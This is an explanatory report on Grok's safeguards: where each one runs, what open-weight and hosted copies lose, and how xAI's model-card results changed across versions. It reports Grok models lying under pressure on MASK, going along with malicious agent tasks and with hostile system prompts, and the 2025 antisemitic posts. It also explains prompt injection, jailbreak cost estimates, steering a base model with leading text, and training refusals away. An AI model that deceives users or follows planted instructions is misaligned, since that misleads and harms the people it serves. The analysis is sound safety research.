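# Grok outside xAI's control: open-weight releases, third-party cloud hosting and the safeguards that remain

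## Which safeguards Grok has and where each one runs

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, develops Grok, a family of large language models, which are programs that answer text with text. The public uses Grok on grok.com, in phone apps and on the social network X. Businesses use it through xAI's API, which lets their own software send requests to xAI's servers and get answers back. Since 2026 the company has also traded as SpaceXAI, a trade name of the same legal entity, XAI LLC (SpaceXAI, *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, 2026).

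A model card is a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed, dated 20 August. Much of what outsiders know about Grok's safeguards comes from xAI's model cards, and so depends on the company's own account.

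A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence allows people to do with it. xAI has released two, Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025. It guards the weights of its other models with encryption, access controls and monitoring for unauthorized transfer, according to its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which explains how the company manages severe risks.

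The long early stage of training, on enormous quantities of text, produces a base model, which can only continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write several more questions in the same style. Post-training then changes the model's weights so that it converses, follows instructions and refuses some requests, and any copy of the weights keeps these effects. A system prompt is text placed before the conversation to specify how the model should behave, such as which role to play or which subjects to avoid. It is not part of the weights, so the model receives it only if the person running the model includes it.

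xAI's safeguards enforce what the company calls its basic refusal policy: its public models should decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes carrying a risk of severe harm to others. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) the company names twelve kinds of forbidden activity. They include child sexual exploitation, violent crime, hacking, attacks on critical infrastructure and the creation of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Part of the enforcement sits in the weights. The rest runs on xAI's servers.

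### The safeguards in the order a request meets them

An input filter, which is a separate model, screens requests to xAI's API and blocks some before the main model answers. For Grok 4, xAI applied filters in both the API and the consumer version, covering biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. If a request trips a weapons filter, the user gets a brief message declining to answer. The weapons filters are deliberately narrow and screen for the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which help would matter most, such as getting around supply controls or carrying out particular laboratory methods. xAI identified these steps with outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. By December 2025 xAI had found no comparable set of steps for cyberattacks and relied on the refusal policy for those.

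xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter let through 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and none of those for restricted chemical knowledge. When testers added prompt injection, meaning planted text that tries to override a system's instructions, the figures rose to 20% for biology and 12% for chemistry. xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries before it is deployed. The filter alone would meet that condition on direct requests but not on injected ones, where the main model's own refusals have to make up the difference.

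xAI does not apply the filters everywhere. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 has filters for severe harms, along with safeguards specific to cyberattacks, "on some deployment surfaces", without naming them.

xAI's servers put a fixed system prompt, the safety prefix, in front of each request that passes the filter. The prefix states the refusal policy and tells the model not to answer queries that show clear intent to violate that policy. According to the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI puts the prefix before every conversation and appends the customer's own system message, if there is one. Customers can therefore add to the prefix but cannot delete it. xAI also found it useful to warn the model in the prompt against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to break its own rules.

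xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), on a model for programming, gives the fullest account of the prefix. It says that xAI inserts the prefix in all its evaluations and production deployments and also used it during safety training, for two reasons. With the policy in the prompt, the model less often invented nonexistent policies while reasoning about a request, and xAI needed less training to get the behaviour it wanted. The second reason matters when somebody else runs the model, because the prefix is not in the weights, and a copy run without it lacks something the training relied on. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI reports that putting the policy in the prompt greatly lowered the response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

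It is unclear whether the prefix still exists in this form. xAI does not describe it in the cards for Grok 4.1, Grok 4.20 or Grok 4.6, though the Grok 4.6 card still lists system prompts as a layer of protection.

Grok's consumer apps use a longer prompt, which covers the product as well as safety. xAI publishes the apps' prompts on GitHub, where SpaceXAI describes them as the prompts for its chat assistant and for the @grok account that answers posts on X. They are evidence about those two products, not the API, and may be unreliable even for those products. As of September 2026, the collection had not changed since 18 November 2025, months before Grok 4.20 reached the apps. In July 2025, software developer Simon Willison pointed out that xAI updated the collection by hand. He had found that its published history didn't include a line that xAI blamed for a run of antisemitic output from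 Grok.

The GitHub user pre63 posted *Safety Instructions*, an unverified copy of what looks like a consumer prompt for Grok 4. It opens with safety rules and an instruction that they override everything after them, then covers subscriptions, search tools and the handling of controversial questions. Its twelve forbidden activities match the list in the Grok 4 Fast card, in the same order. If the copy is genuine, the consumer prompt is a safety text much like the API's, followed by product instructions. The consumer version of Grok 4 had one further protection because xAI did not let its users supply their own system prompts.

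API customers can supply their own system prompt, which is the next thing that shapes the answer. They may use it to tighten the rules, for example by forbidding adult content. To stop them from loosening the rules, xAI trains its models to rank the safety policy above the rest of the system prompt, and the system prompt above the user's messages. The idea comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which xAI cites. In that paper's example, an assistant looks up a basketball score, and one of the search results contains an instruction to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. A model that has learned the ranking gives search results the lowest priority and ignores the instruction.

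The ranking does not hold perfectly, and a model that follows system prompts more closely also follows bad ones more closely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in 32% of the automated test scenarios where the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI calls this a side effect of better instruction-following.

The next safeguard is refusal, which the model learned in post-training. For Grok 4.20, xAI first trained the model on examples that reason through the refusal policy before answering. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones, on a mix of harmless and harmful queries, so that the model would refuse queries with clear criminal intent but not those that are merely sensitive. xAI says in its framework that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific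 training data.

Some outside evidence suggests that this layer provides much of the protection in at least one field. LatchBio, which tests models on biological research tasks, ran Grok 4.6 on disguised attempts to get dangerous help, mixed with routine laboratory work that resembles them. It attributed the good results mainly to the model's intelligence rather than to input classifiers or system flags, which set Grok apart from other models it had assessed. xAI says the model reasoned about each task and its surroundings to assess intent, and often noticed that the stated purpose did not fit the files it was given. The results offer some hope that the protection will remain when others run the weights. But LatchBio tested the version that xAI was serving at the time, and comparing the model with its input classifiers cannot separate refusals learned in training from refusals caused by a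 system prompt.

The last safeguard is action against a user's account, which comes only after misuse. xAI's acceptable use policy, its written rules on what users may do with the model, covers all use of Grok through its apps, X and the API. A company that serves a model knows which account sent a request and can warn the user or close the account. xAI's cards cite the policy but don't describe how the company enforces it. xAI says it watches Grok's public exchanges on X and responds quickly to problems there, but it acknowledges that most AI use is private, which limits how much reports from outsiders can help.

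xAI can also relax these protections for people it trusts. The framework allows the company to let vetted users, such as safety auditors or large enterprise customers under contract, receive answers that it would otherwise block. For Grok 4.6 it gave outside evaluators an unrestricted configuration so that they could measure the model's hacking ability.

### One harmful request on three routes

Suppose that someone asks Grok for help in growing a dangerous pathogen and says outright that he means to infect people with it.

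If he sends the request through xAI's API, every safeguard can apply. The input filter covers this subject and will probably stop him. If it does not, the model receives the safety prefix and any system prompt from the customer before his request, and it has been trained to refuse. If it answers anyway, xAI still has an account it can trace. According to xAI's description of Grok 4, the filter did not cover ransomware, so the prefix and the training would have had to stop a request for that.

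Under managed hosting, a cloud company runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it, as Microsoft does with Grok on Azure AI Foundry (since renamed Microsoft Foundry). The model keeps the refusals built into its weights. xAI's input filter is a separate model and its safety prefix is a separate text, so they work only if xAI supplies them and the host installs them, or if the host sends each request through xAI's servers. xAI's wording leaves unclear whether hosted versions of Grok have these two safeguards. xAI wrote that "all" production deployments of Grok Code Fast 1 insert the prefix, and it also offered that model through outside partners. For Grok 4 Fast, it wrote only that it deploys the model with the prefix "in our API".

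The host adds its own safeguards. Microsoft filters prompts and answers with Azure AI Content Safety. Its catalogue page for the newest model, *Grok 4.6*, also prohibits attempts to bypass the built-in safety mechanisms and any use that violates Microsoft's responsible AI requirements. If a user's account were closed, it would be a Microsoft account rather than an xAI account.

A gateway can look much the same to the customer, but it passes requests on to a model that someone else runs, often the developer. SpaceXAI lists OpenRouter, Vercel, Cloudflare and Snowflake among the gateways to Grok 4.6. If a gateway forwards the pathogen request to xAI's servers, the company's filter and prefix can act on it as they would on a direct request, although xAI may see only the gateway as its customer.

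Someone running a downloaded copy of Grok uses the model without going through a provider's server, and decides whether any filter runs and what the system prompt contains, if there is one. The only remaining safeguards are those that post-training left in the weights, and the user can remove them with further training. Grok-1 has none to remove because xAI released it as a base model. A licence or use policy may still forbid what the user is doing, but no one monitors the machine and there is no account to close.

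| Safeguard | Where it runs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | On xAI's servers, before the main model | xAI, which may also exempt vetted users; a host or downloader can do without it |
| Safety prefix | In the text that xAI's servers place before each conversation | xAI; a host or downloader can leave it out, but an API customer cannot |
| Customer's system prompt | In the customer's software, which sends it with the request | The customer |
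| Refusals learned in post-training | In the weights, wherever the model runs | No one by a simple setting; anyone who holds the weights can train them away |
| Account enforcement | In the records of the company that sells access | That company; a downloaded copy has none |

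## How much of Grok's safety depends on the prompt: xAI's own tests

A copy of Grok that runs without the safety prefix loses whatever protection the prefix gave it. A simple way to measure the loss is to put the same harmful requests to the model with and without the prefix and compare the response rates. xAI writes as though it has made this comparison, but its model cards give almost no results for the model without the prefix, and the test conditions change from one card to the next.

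### Grok 4: results with the safeguards on

The Grok 4 card of August 2025 covers the two versions customers were using, the API and the consumer version. To test refusals, xAI wrote thousands of requests, in several languages, that showed clear criminal intent, and had another model judge whether Grok refused them. The response rate, meaning the share of requests Grok didn't refuse, was 0.00 for both versions. When xAI added a jailbreak to the user's message, the rate was still 0.00 for the API version and 0.01 for the consumer version. With a jailbreak in the system message, which only API customers can write, the rate was also 0.01.

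xAI tested Grok 4 as an agent too, meaning a model that takes a series of actions with software tools. AgentHarm is a benchmark of openly malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, and Grok 4 went along with 14% of them. AgentDojo plants instructions that try to draw an agent away from its assigned task, for example into sending out private data. Those attacks succeeded 2% of the time.

xAI gives the prompt much of the credit, writing that the refusal policy in it "greatly reduces" harmful answers. But its table has one column for the API version and one for the consumer version, and both had the safeguards on. Without a column for the model on its own, nobody can work out the size of the effect. A fall from 60% to zero would fit xAI's wording, and a fall from 5% to zero arguably would too. For a host that leaves out the prefix, the first would mean that its copy answers most harmful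 requests, and the second that it loses very little.

A column for the unprotected model would still leave some questions open. xAI's prompt combined several instructions, including the refusal policy, the warning against jailbreaks and a request to be honest. xAI had also given the model safety training, and it doesn't say whether the input filters ran during the refusal test. The published 0.00 is also rounded and covers anything below half a percent, so in a set of 3,000 requests Grok could have answered as many as 14.

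The test of hostile system messages is also less relevant to other hosts than it looks. xAI's prefix comes before anything an API customer writes, so the refusal policy was presumably still in the prompt when the model received the jailbreak. Another host may omit that policy.

There is little outside evidence on the missing figure. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* reports that a single-sentence message was enough to get disallowed content from Grok 4 when it had no system prompt. With a basic system prompt, the model scored 98.81% on the company's safety tests and 90.74% on its security tests. SplxAI was promoting a product that strengthens system prompts, which gave it a reason to make the unprotected model look bad. Because Grok 4's weights are not public, SplxAI must have reached the model through a hosted service, where xAI may have been inserting its own text. The result agrees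 with xAI's claim that the prompt matters a great deal, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

### Honesty in Grok 4 Fast: the one case with both figures

xAI has published both figures for one protective instruction, and it concerns lying. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model tells the truth under pressure. The tester first asks a question in a setting where a false answer would be useful. He then asks for the model's belief in a separate, neutral setting and compares the two answers. Suppose that a system prompt casts the model as press officer for a company with a faulty product. If the model acknowledges the fault when asked neutrally but denies it as press officer, that counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

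Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%, with an instruction to be honest already in its prompt. xAI reports that this instruction lowered the rate, but again doesn't give the starting rate. Grok Code Fast 1, the programming model whose card came out six days later, had a rate of 71.9%. xAI suggested that its safety training may be partly to blame, because it teaches the model to answer every request that does not express clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI did not consider the result a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. But xAI's framework calls for a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK before deployment. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release violated the safety policy xAI had published that same month.

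Grok 4 Fast followed in September 2025. It can answer with or without reasoning first, and xAI tested both modes on a near-final version. The response rate to plain harmful requests was 0.00 in both modes. On AgentHarm, the model complied with 8% of tasks with reasoning and 10% without.

The system prompt xAI used for Grok 4 Fast contained no instruction to be honest. With that prompt, the dishonesty rate was 47% with reasoning and 63% without. xAI then added three short sentences that said who had built the model and told it to answer factual questions truthfully and to remind the user of the truth if asked to present false information. The rate fell to 21% with reasoning and 54% without.

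| Grok 4 Fast on MASK | Deployed prompt | Honesty instruction added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% | 26 points lower, a fall of more than half |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% | 9 points lower, a fall of about one seventh |

A few words in the prompt cut lies by more than half when the model reasoned first, but by only about a seventh when it didn't. This is probably because a model that reasons first has a chance to apply the instruction to the case in front of it. xAI had seen something similar in Grok 4, whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned acting honestly. If that explanation is right, a host that turns off reasoning for speed would get less from any protective prompt, though the evidence is limited to one test on one model.

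The deployed product did not include the sentences that worked. xAI instead recommended that developers whose applications depend on truthfulness add them and keep reasoning turned on. For this behaviour, customers of xAI's API therefore had to add the safeguard themselves, as customers of any other host did.

The same ratio can't be assumed to hold for refusals. The added sentences were instructions to be honest, which is exactly what MASK measures, and the deployed prompt had previously contained no such instruction. xAI had trained the model to refuse to help with crimes, so removing the refusal policy from the prompt might make less difference than removing the honesty instruction. It might also make more difference, because the safety training relied on the prefix, at least for Grok Code Fast 1.

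### Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20: more of the protection moves into training

In November 2025, xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt and reported the input filter separately, which makes the results easier to interpret. The version that reasons before answering responded to 7% of plain harmful requests, and the faster version to 5%. Grok 4 had scored 0.00 on supposedly the same test, so this looks like a step backwards.

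xAI had found a mistake in its earlier work. The test set existed in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, but the earlier cards had reported results for the English requests only. The Grok 4.1 figures were the first true multilingual ones, and xAI warned against comparing them directly with older results. The correction also weakens the earlier zeros, because they carry no information about how the older models handle harmful requests in Arabic or Chinese. A host with customers in those languages could not have known this from the cards.

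Oddly, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered 2% of requests that came with a jailbreak, against 7% of plain ones. The jailbreak figure may be lower because of which requests xAI counted. xAI describes the jailbreak test as measuring whether an attack gets the model to answer requests it would previously have refused, so the total may exclude requests the model already answered without a jailbreak.

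xAI had used the prompt to make Grok 4 more honest, but it trained Grok 4.1 to be honest instead. xAI writes that this training lowered the rate of lying. It reports dishonesty rates of 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 46% for the faster one, both slightly worse than Grok 4's 43%. The claim may be true, but xAI again gives only one side of the comparison, with no figure for Grok 4.1 before the training.

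xAI went further in the same direction with Grok 4.20 in April 2026, training it on examples that reason through the refusal policy. In ordinary chat, tested in the full set of languages, xAI reports a response rate to harmful requests of 0.00 without jailbreaks and 1% or less with them. In a mode where several copies of the model work together, the rate was 2% with a jailbreak in the user's message.

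Grok 4.20 did worse on the agent tests, complying with 30% of AgentHarm's tasks, while 33% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. xAI says the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm and mentions real-time safety monitoring as a possible addition. AgentHarm's tasks are openly malicious and xAI used no jailbreaks, so 30% compliance is a real weakness. Refusals learned in chat may carry over poorly to tasks with tools, and the safety prefix may have been holding the rate down in earlier models. xAI doesn't say whether it used the prefix in these tests. The first explanation calls for more training, which only xAI can easily do, and the second for a better prompt, which any host can write.

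xAI also ran an automated audit, in which a program takes scenarios written by people, builds them out in detail and puts pressure on the model to misbehave. It ran the audit on Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which makes this one of the few fair comparisons between models in the cards. The figures are the share of scenarios in which the model cooperated with misuse.

| Setting | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
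|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Tasks with tools | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| System prompt that encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

Grok 4.20 did best of the three models in ordinary chat, with a rate of 14%, but worst under a hostile system prompt, with 32%. Since xAI lists the hostile prompts as an addition to the agent tests, the fairer baseline may be the 18% rate on those tests without them. The hostile prompt then adds 14 percentage points instead of 18. It did not raise the rate for Grok 4.

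xAI blames this on improved instruction-following, and tentatively credits the same trait for the fall in dishonesty on MASK, from 43% for Grok 4 to 27%. If both explanations are right, instruction-following matters more outside xAI's control, where the host chooses the system prompt.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6: testing everything at once

For its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026), xAI went back to testing the model with its safeguards on. Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of harmful requests in a new multilingual set, where the intent ranged from clear to well hidden, and with 0.73% of requests that came with jailbreaks. It complied with none of the requests about child sexual abuse. With all safeguards on, it refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests.

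The card for Grok 4.6, published in August 2026, also gives Grok 4.5's figures for comparison. Some results improved. Compliance with general harmful requests fell slightly, to 0.93%, refusals of dangerous biology and chemistry requests rose to 100%, and xAI's standard set of jailbreaks succeeded 0.04% of the time. But compliance on StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, and failures on self-harm requests rose from 0.50% to 0.84%. SpaceXAI also tested attacks that run over many turns of conversation, and 1% of those succeeded.

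The Grok 4.6 results cover the production safeguards combined, and SpaceXAI doesn't report what each layer contributes. One test in the card, BioUseBench, comes closer to showing this because it counts refusals. It is one of the biology and chemistry capability tests, which SpaceXAI ran without production safeguards unless it stated otherwise, because refusals would hide what the model can do. On BioUseBench's most severe questions, which are not malicious but whose answers could help someone with dangerous biological work, Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% and Grok 4.5 refused 83.3%.

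SpaceXAI doesn't say which safeguards it removed. If they include the system prompt, most of the caution on these questions is in the weights, which would fit LatchBio's view that Grok 4.6's good behaviour in laboratory tasks came mainly from the model itself. SpaceXAI also gives no figure for the same questions with the safeguards on, so comparing the 90.7% with the 100% from the other biology test doesn't show what the safeguards add.

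Outside tests of Grok 4.5 have been less favorable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports what it would cost an attacker to find a working jailbreak with the researchers' toolkit. Grok 4.5 was the most vulnerable of the four models tested. An attack that drew out harmful information in every area covered cost $58 to develop, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Some of the successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find on public forums. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

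These findings can both be right, because xAI's 0.73% is the share of a collection of attacks that succeeded, while the leaderboard measures how hard it is to find one that succeeds, and an attacker needs only one. The ranking of models also depends on the test. In HackerBench, xAI's internal test of hacking requests, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful and ambiguous requests and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%, the reverse of what the leaderboard would suggest. OpenAI may have chosen to allow more of the ambiguous requests, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. In its own tests, Microsoft found one version of Grok 4.1 less safe than the other models it had evaluated for a similar offering.

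### Why the cards do not show a trend

The headline dishonesty rate fell from 43% to under 2% in a year, but much of that drop may come from changes in the test.

| Model and date of card | What xAI tested | Harmful requests answered | AgentHarm | Dishonesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | Deployed versions, with system prompt | 0.00, English only | 14% | 43%, with an honesty instruction |
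| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Final version, with safety prefix | 0.00, English only | 17% | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Near-final version | 0.00, English only | 8% | 47%, without an honesty instruction |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Model with production prompt, filter tested separately | 7%, six languages | 14% | 49%, after honesty training |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Underlying model, prompt not stated | 0.00, six languages | 30% | 27%, on a modified test |
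| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Model with standard safeguards | 1.1%, new requests | Not reported | 0.67%, with new grading |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Model with production safeguards | 0.93%, new requests | Not reported | 1.90%, with new grading |

*The figures for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 are for the versions that reason before answering, and those for Grok 4.20 are for its single-agent mode.*

The MASK column contains at least three different tests. xAI followed the original method for Grok 4, used a modified set of questions for Grok 4.20, and changed the grading for Grok 4.5 so that an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. That change is reasonable, because playing a role is not lying, but it excludes an unknown share of the cases that counted against earlier models. Under the new grading, the dishonesty rate rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to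 1.90% for Grok 4.6.

The comparison between Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast is misleading for a different reason: the prompt for Grok 4 included an honesty instruction and the prompt for Grok 4 Fast did not. The models look about equally honest at 43% and 47%, but Grok 4 Fast scored 21% when the instruction was added. A buyer who chose between them on the published rates would have been comparing prompts as much as models.

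The safest comparisons are between models that xAI ran through the same test and reported in a single card, as in the Grok 4.20 audit. The next best is probably between the refusal results of Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which come from the same kind of multilingual test. The fall from 0.07 to 0.00 suggests that the newer training helped. xAI may have tested Grok 4.20 without a safety prompt, which would make the improvement more impressive, but the card doesn't make this clear. The five AgentHarm rates are much the same, with Grok 4.20's the highest.

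The cards also don't cover the newest model that other companies offer. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* already lists Grok 4.7, so even the results for Grok 4.6 may not describe the model a cloud customer is using.

### July 2025: when the instructions caused the harm

The prompt can also make Grok less safe. On 8 July 2025 the @grok account on X posted a series of antisemitic messages, praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and took steps to stop the account from producing more.

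A few days later xAI apologized and blamed an update to the code that feeds the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. It said the update had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led the bot to echo extremist posts when it should have ignored or rejected them. The company removed the old code.

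Critics replied that a prompt could not have pushed a safer model so far. The instructions were crude, but none told Grok to praise Hitler. A person told to be blunt and to match the tone of a conversation would not normally do so, and a model with firmer training should not either. On this view, the update only exposed a weakness already in the weights.

Both accounts could be true, because the instructions may have set off the episode, as xAI says, while the training left the model open to it. Judging how much each contributed would require testing the same model with and without the instructions, and preferably another company's model with the same instructions. The cards report no such experiment, and outsiders would have had difficulty running it because xAI's published prompts were incomplete. The audit of Grok 4.20, a later model, gives the critics some support because it found that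 a hostile system prompt could still nearly double the model's cooperation with misuse.

The response rates in the cards would not have warned of the 8 July posts. They measure how often a model helps with serious crimes, and xAI's list of forbidden activities does not include praising a dictator, so a model could score 0.00 and still write those posts.

xAI again turned to the prompt when a related problem appeared in Grok 4, which it released the same month. The model was finding the "MechaHitler" meme in its web searches and repeating it. xAI's statement, which Willison quoted, says that the company dealt with this by changing the prompts. A similar dispute followed the release of Grok 4.1 Fast, when Grok produced absurdly flattering claims about Musk and he blamed "adversarial prompting" by users. VentureBeat pointed out that he had not addressed whether training had also tilted the model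 in his favour, or whether the API version differed from the one that had produced the flattery.

A host running Grok on its own machines doesn't receive xAI's prompts, whether harmful or useful. If xAI is right that the faulty instructions in July 2025 were in its code for X, a host running the same model would have avoided the problem. If the critics are right, the host would still have received a model that careless instructions can push into extremism, and it could write such instructions itself.

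## Grok-1: base-model weights released in 2024

The released Grok-1 weights come without xAI's prompts or safety training. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (17 March 2024) describes the download as a raw checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at the end of the first training stage in October 2023. It is a base model, meaning that xAI had not yet tuned it for conversation or any other purpose.

Grok-1 has 314 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts design. Each of its 64 layers contains eight sub-networks called experts, and a router picks two of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About a quarter of the weights, or 79 billion, are therefore active for any one token. This means the model needs much less computation than its size suggests, but it doesn't reduce the memory required. The router may pick any of the eight experts for the next token, so a machine has to keep all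 of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed.

xAI's *Grok-1* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offers the weights in a format that uses eight bits for each one. Eight bits make a byte, so 314 billion weights take up about 314 GB. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, gives the size of the full download as 318.24 GB. xAI also published a short program for loading the model. xAI warned that this program handled the experts inefficiently, because it had written the code to check that the model ran correctly.

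### What the chatbot had and the download lacks

At the time, subscribers to X's Premium+ service, which cost $16 a month, were using a chatbot built on a version of Grok-1 that xAI had trained further. According to xAI's November 2023 model card, the company fine-tuned that version on extensive feedback from people and from Grok-0, a smaller prototype. Early testers also tried it out, sometimes trying to make it misbehave. The released weights include none of this later training.

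The chatbot could also search and draw on live posts from X. The released weights include neither feature, so anyone who wants current information from Grok-1 has to build a search system for it.

The model card mentions neither prompts nor filters, so it is harder to tell which ones the release left out. The chatbot probably had a system prompt, since users could switch between a joking "fun mode" and a regular one, but xAI did not include a prompt with the weights. On the day of the release, a Hugging Face user opened a discussion titled *Fun Mode* on the model's page. Another user replied that this was the base model, not the one trained to follow instructions.

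The chatbot's own safeguards may have been fairly weak. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) promoted it as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, though TechCrunch (2023) reported that Musk had implied it would still refuse some sensitive queries. The release may therefore have removed less protection than a similar release by a more cautious company would have. Nobody outside xAI could measure how much protection the release removed, because xAI did not release the post-trained Grok-1 for comparison.

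### What a base model does with a harmful request

A chat model is trained to answer or decline requests, whereas a base model only continues the text. If someone types "How do I start a car without the key?", a base model may produce an answer, because answers often follow such questions on the internet. It may also produce a locksmith's advertisement, or a forum reply saying that the person sounds like a thief. The forum reply looks like a refusal, but the model is only imitating someone who disapproves, and on the next attempt it may give instructions.

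Grok-1 behaved like this with harmless questions too. In a Hugging Face thread, *How to launch grok-1-IQ3_XS-split-00001-of-00009.gguf?*, one user reported that when asked who it was, the model introduced itself as Sara, a UX designer from San Francisco and "a huge bookworm". The user asked whether a setting would fix this, and another user explained that the model needed further training, as base models usually do.

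A user can get a particular kind of text from a base model by writing a beginning that leads to it. Given the title and first line of a car repair manual, the model will most likely continue the manual. The user can also write several questions with full answers and put a new question at the end, so that another answer fits the pattern. This requires no jailbreak, because a base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests.

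A response rate would therefore be a poor measure of Grok-1's safety. Blunt requests might draw few useful answers, and a tester who counted every other output as a refusal would make the model look safe. If the tester rewrote the same requests as unfinished manuals, the response rate would probably rise sharply, even though the model had not changed.

xAI's safety prefix would not work as intended either. A base model has not learned to obey a system prompt, let alone to rank it above the user's messages. A host could begin each conversation by describing an assistant that refuses criminal requests, and refusals would then become more likely because they fit the text. But a user could write a passage that leads the model somewhere else. An input filter would be more dependable, since it works the same way whatever Grok-1 has learned.

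xAI may still have built one safeguard into these weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learned it. xAI described the text only as a large amount of data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

There is little published testing of Grok-1's safety. The main independent test is by engineers at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. In *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave the model the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to offensive text, and used an automated tool to score how toxic its continuations were.

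| Model | Average toxicity score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.222 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.255 |
| Grok-1 | 0.355 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.378 |

Grok-1's score was about 60% higher than OpenAI's GPT-4's and slightly lower than that of Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral's open-weight model. The test suits a base model because the model only has to continue a given text. However, it measures offensive language, so a model could score well and still write instructions for a weapon.

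Asif and colleagues suggested that the toxicity might be intentional, because xAI had advertised Grok's "rebellious streak". That seems unlikely, because xAI was advertising the chatbot and would have added most of its personality in later training that the released model never had. The missing training, which they also acknowledged, is a simpler explanation for the score.

### A licence with no rules on use

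xAI released both the code and the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence for open-source software. It lets anyone use the model, change it, pass on copies and sell products built on it. VentureBeat summarized the conditions: people who redistribute the model must include the licence and copyright notice and state what they have changed, and they receive no warranty. The licence does not let them use xAI's trademarks either, so a company cannot rely on it to sell its own product under the name Grok.

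None of these conditions restricts what people do with the model. Using Grok-1 to write fraudulent emails might be illegal, but it would not breach the licence. Nor does the licence require a company that turns the model into a public chatbot to add a filter, test the chatbot or stop children from using it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture-of-experts model* (2024) noted that the release came with no ethical or safety guidelines, and that the model was probably less safety-oriented than comparable ones, if it was safety-oriented at all.

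xAI cannot easily change its mind about this. The rights that Apache 2.0 grants are perpetual and irrevocable, so xAI could put a later model under stricter terms, as it did with Grok 2.5, but could not impose them on copies of Grok-1. It also distributed the weights as a torrent, a method in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so deleting the original would not remove the copies.

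### What others built from it

Most of the documented work on Grok-1 made it easier to run. HPC-AI Tech, the company behind the Colossal-AI software, converted the model from JAX, the framework xAI had used, to the more common PyTorch. *Grok-1 (PyTorch Version)* describes how the company translated the code and converted the files, and mentions no chat or safety training. Arki05, a Hugging Face user, made smaller versions by storing each weight less precisely. The files, described in *Grok-1 GGUF Quantizations*, range from 112 GB to 260 GB and work with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own machine.

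Hardware companies used Grok-1 to demonstrate their products. Dell's *Running Grok-1 on JAX with Multiple GPUs* (2024) shows it running on a server with AMD graphics processors (GPUs). AMD's software can also compress Grok-1, and the instructions for *Grok-1-FP8-KV*, a version compressed this way, include a check for lost accuracy. The check measures how well the model predicts text. It doesn't test safety, but Grok-1 is a base model and had no refusals for compression to remove.

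One project did train the model further. *Hands-on Training and Inference with Grok 300B*, a guide from the Chinese model-sharing platform ModelScope, describes training Grok-1 for a single task, writing the question that matches a given passage and answer. In one example, the passage compares television versions of a martial-arts novel and the answer names one of them. The trained model's output, a question about which version was best, matched the reference text exactly.

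ModelScope used about 10,000 Chinese examples and LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training took about four hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. ModelScope does not mention any safety examples, and a model that writes questions about passages has little need for them.

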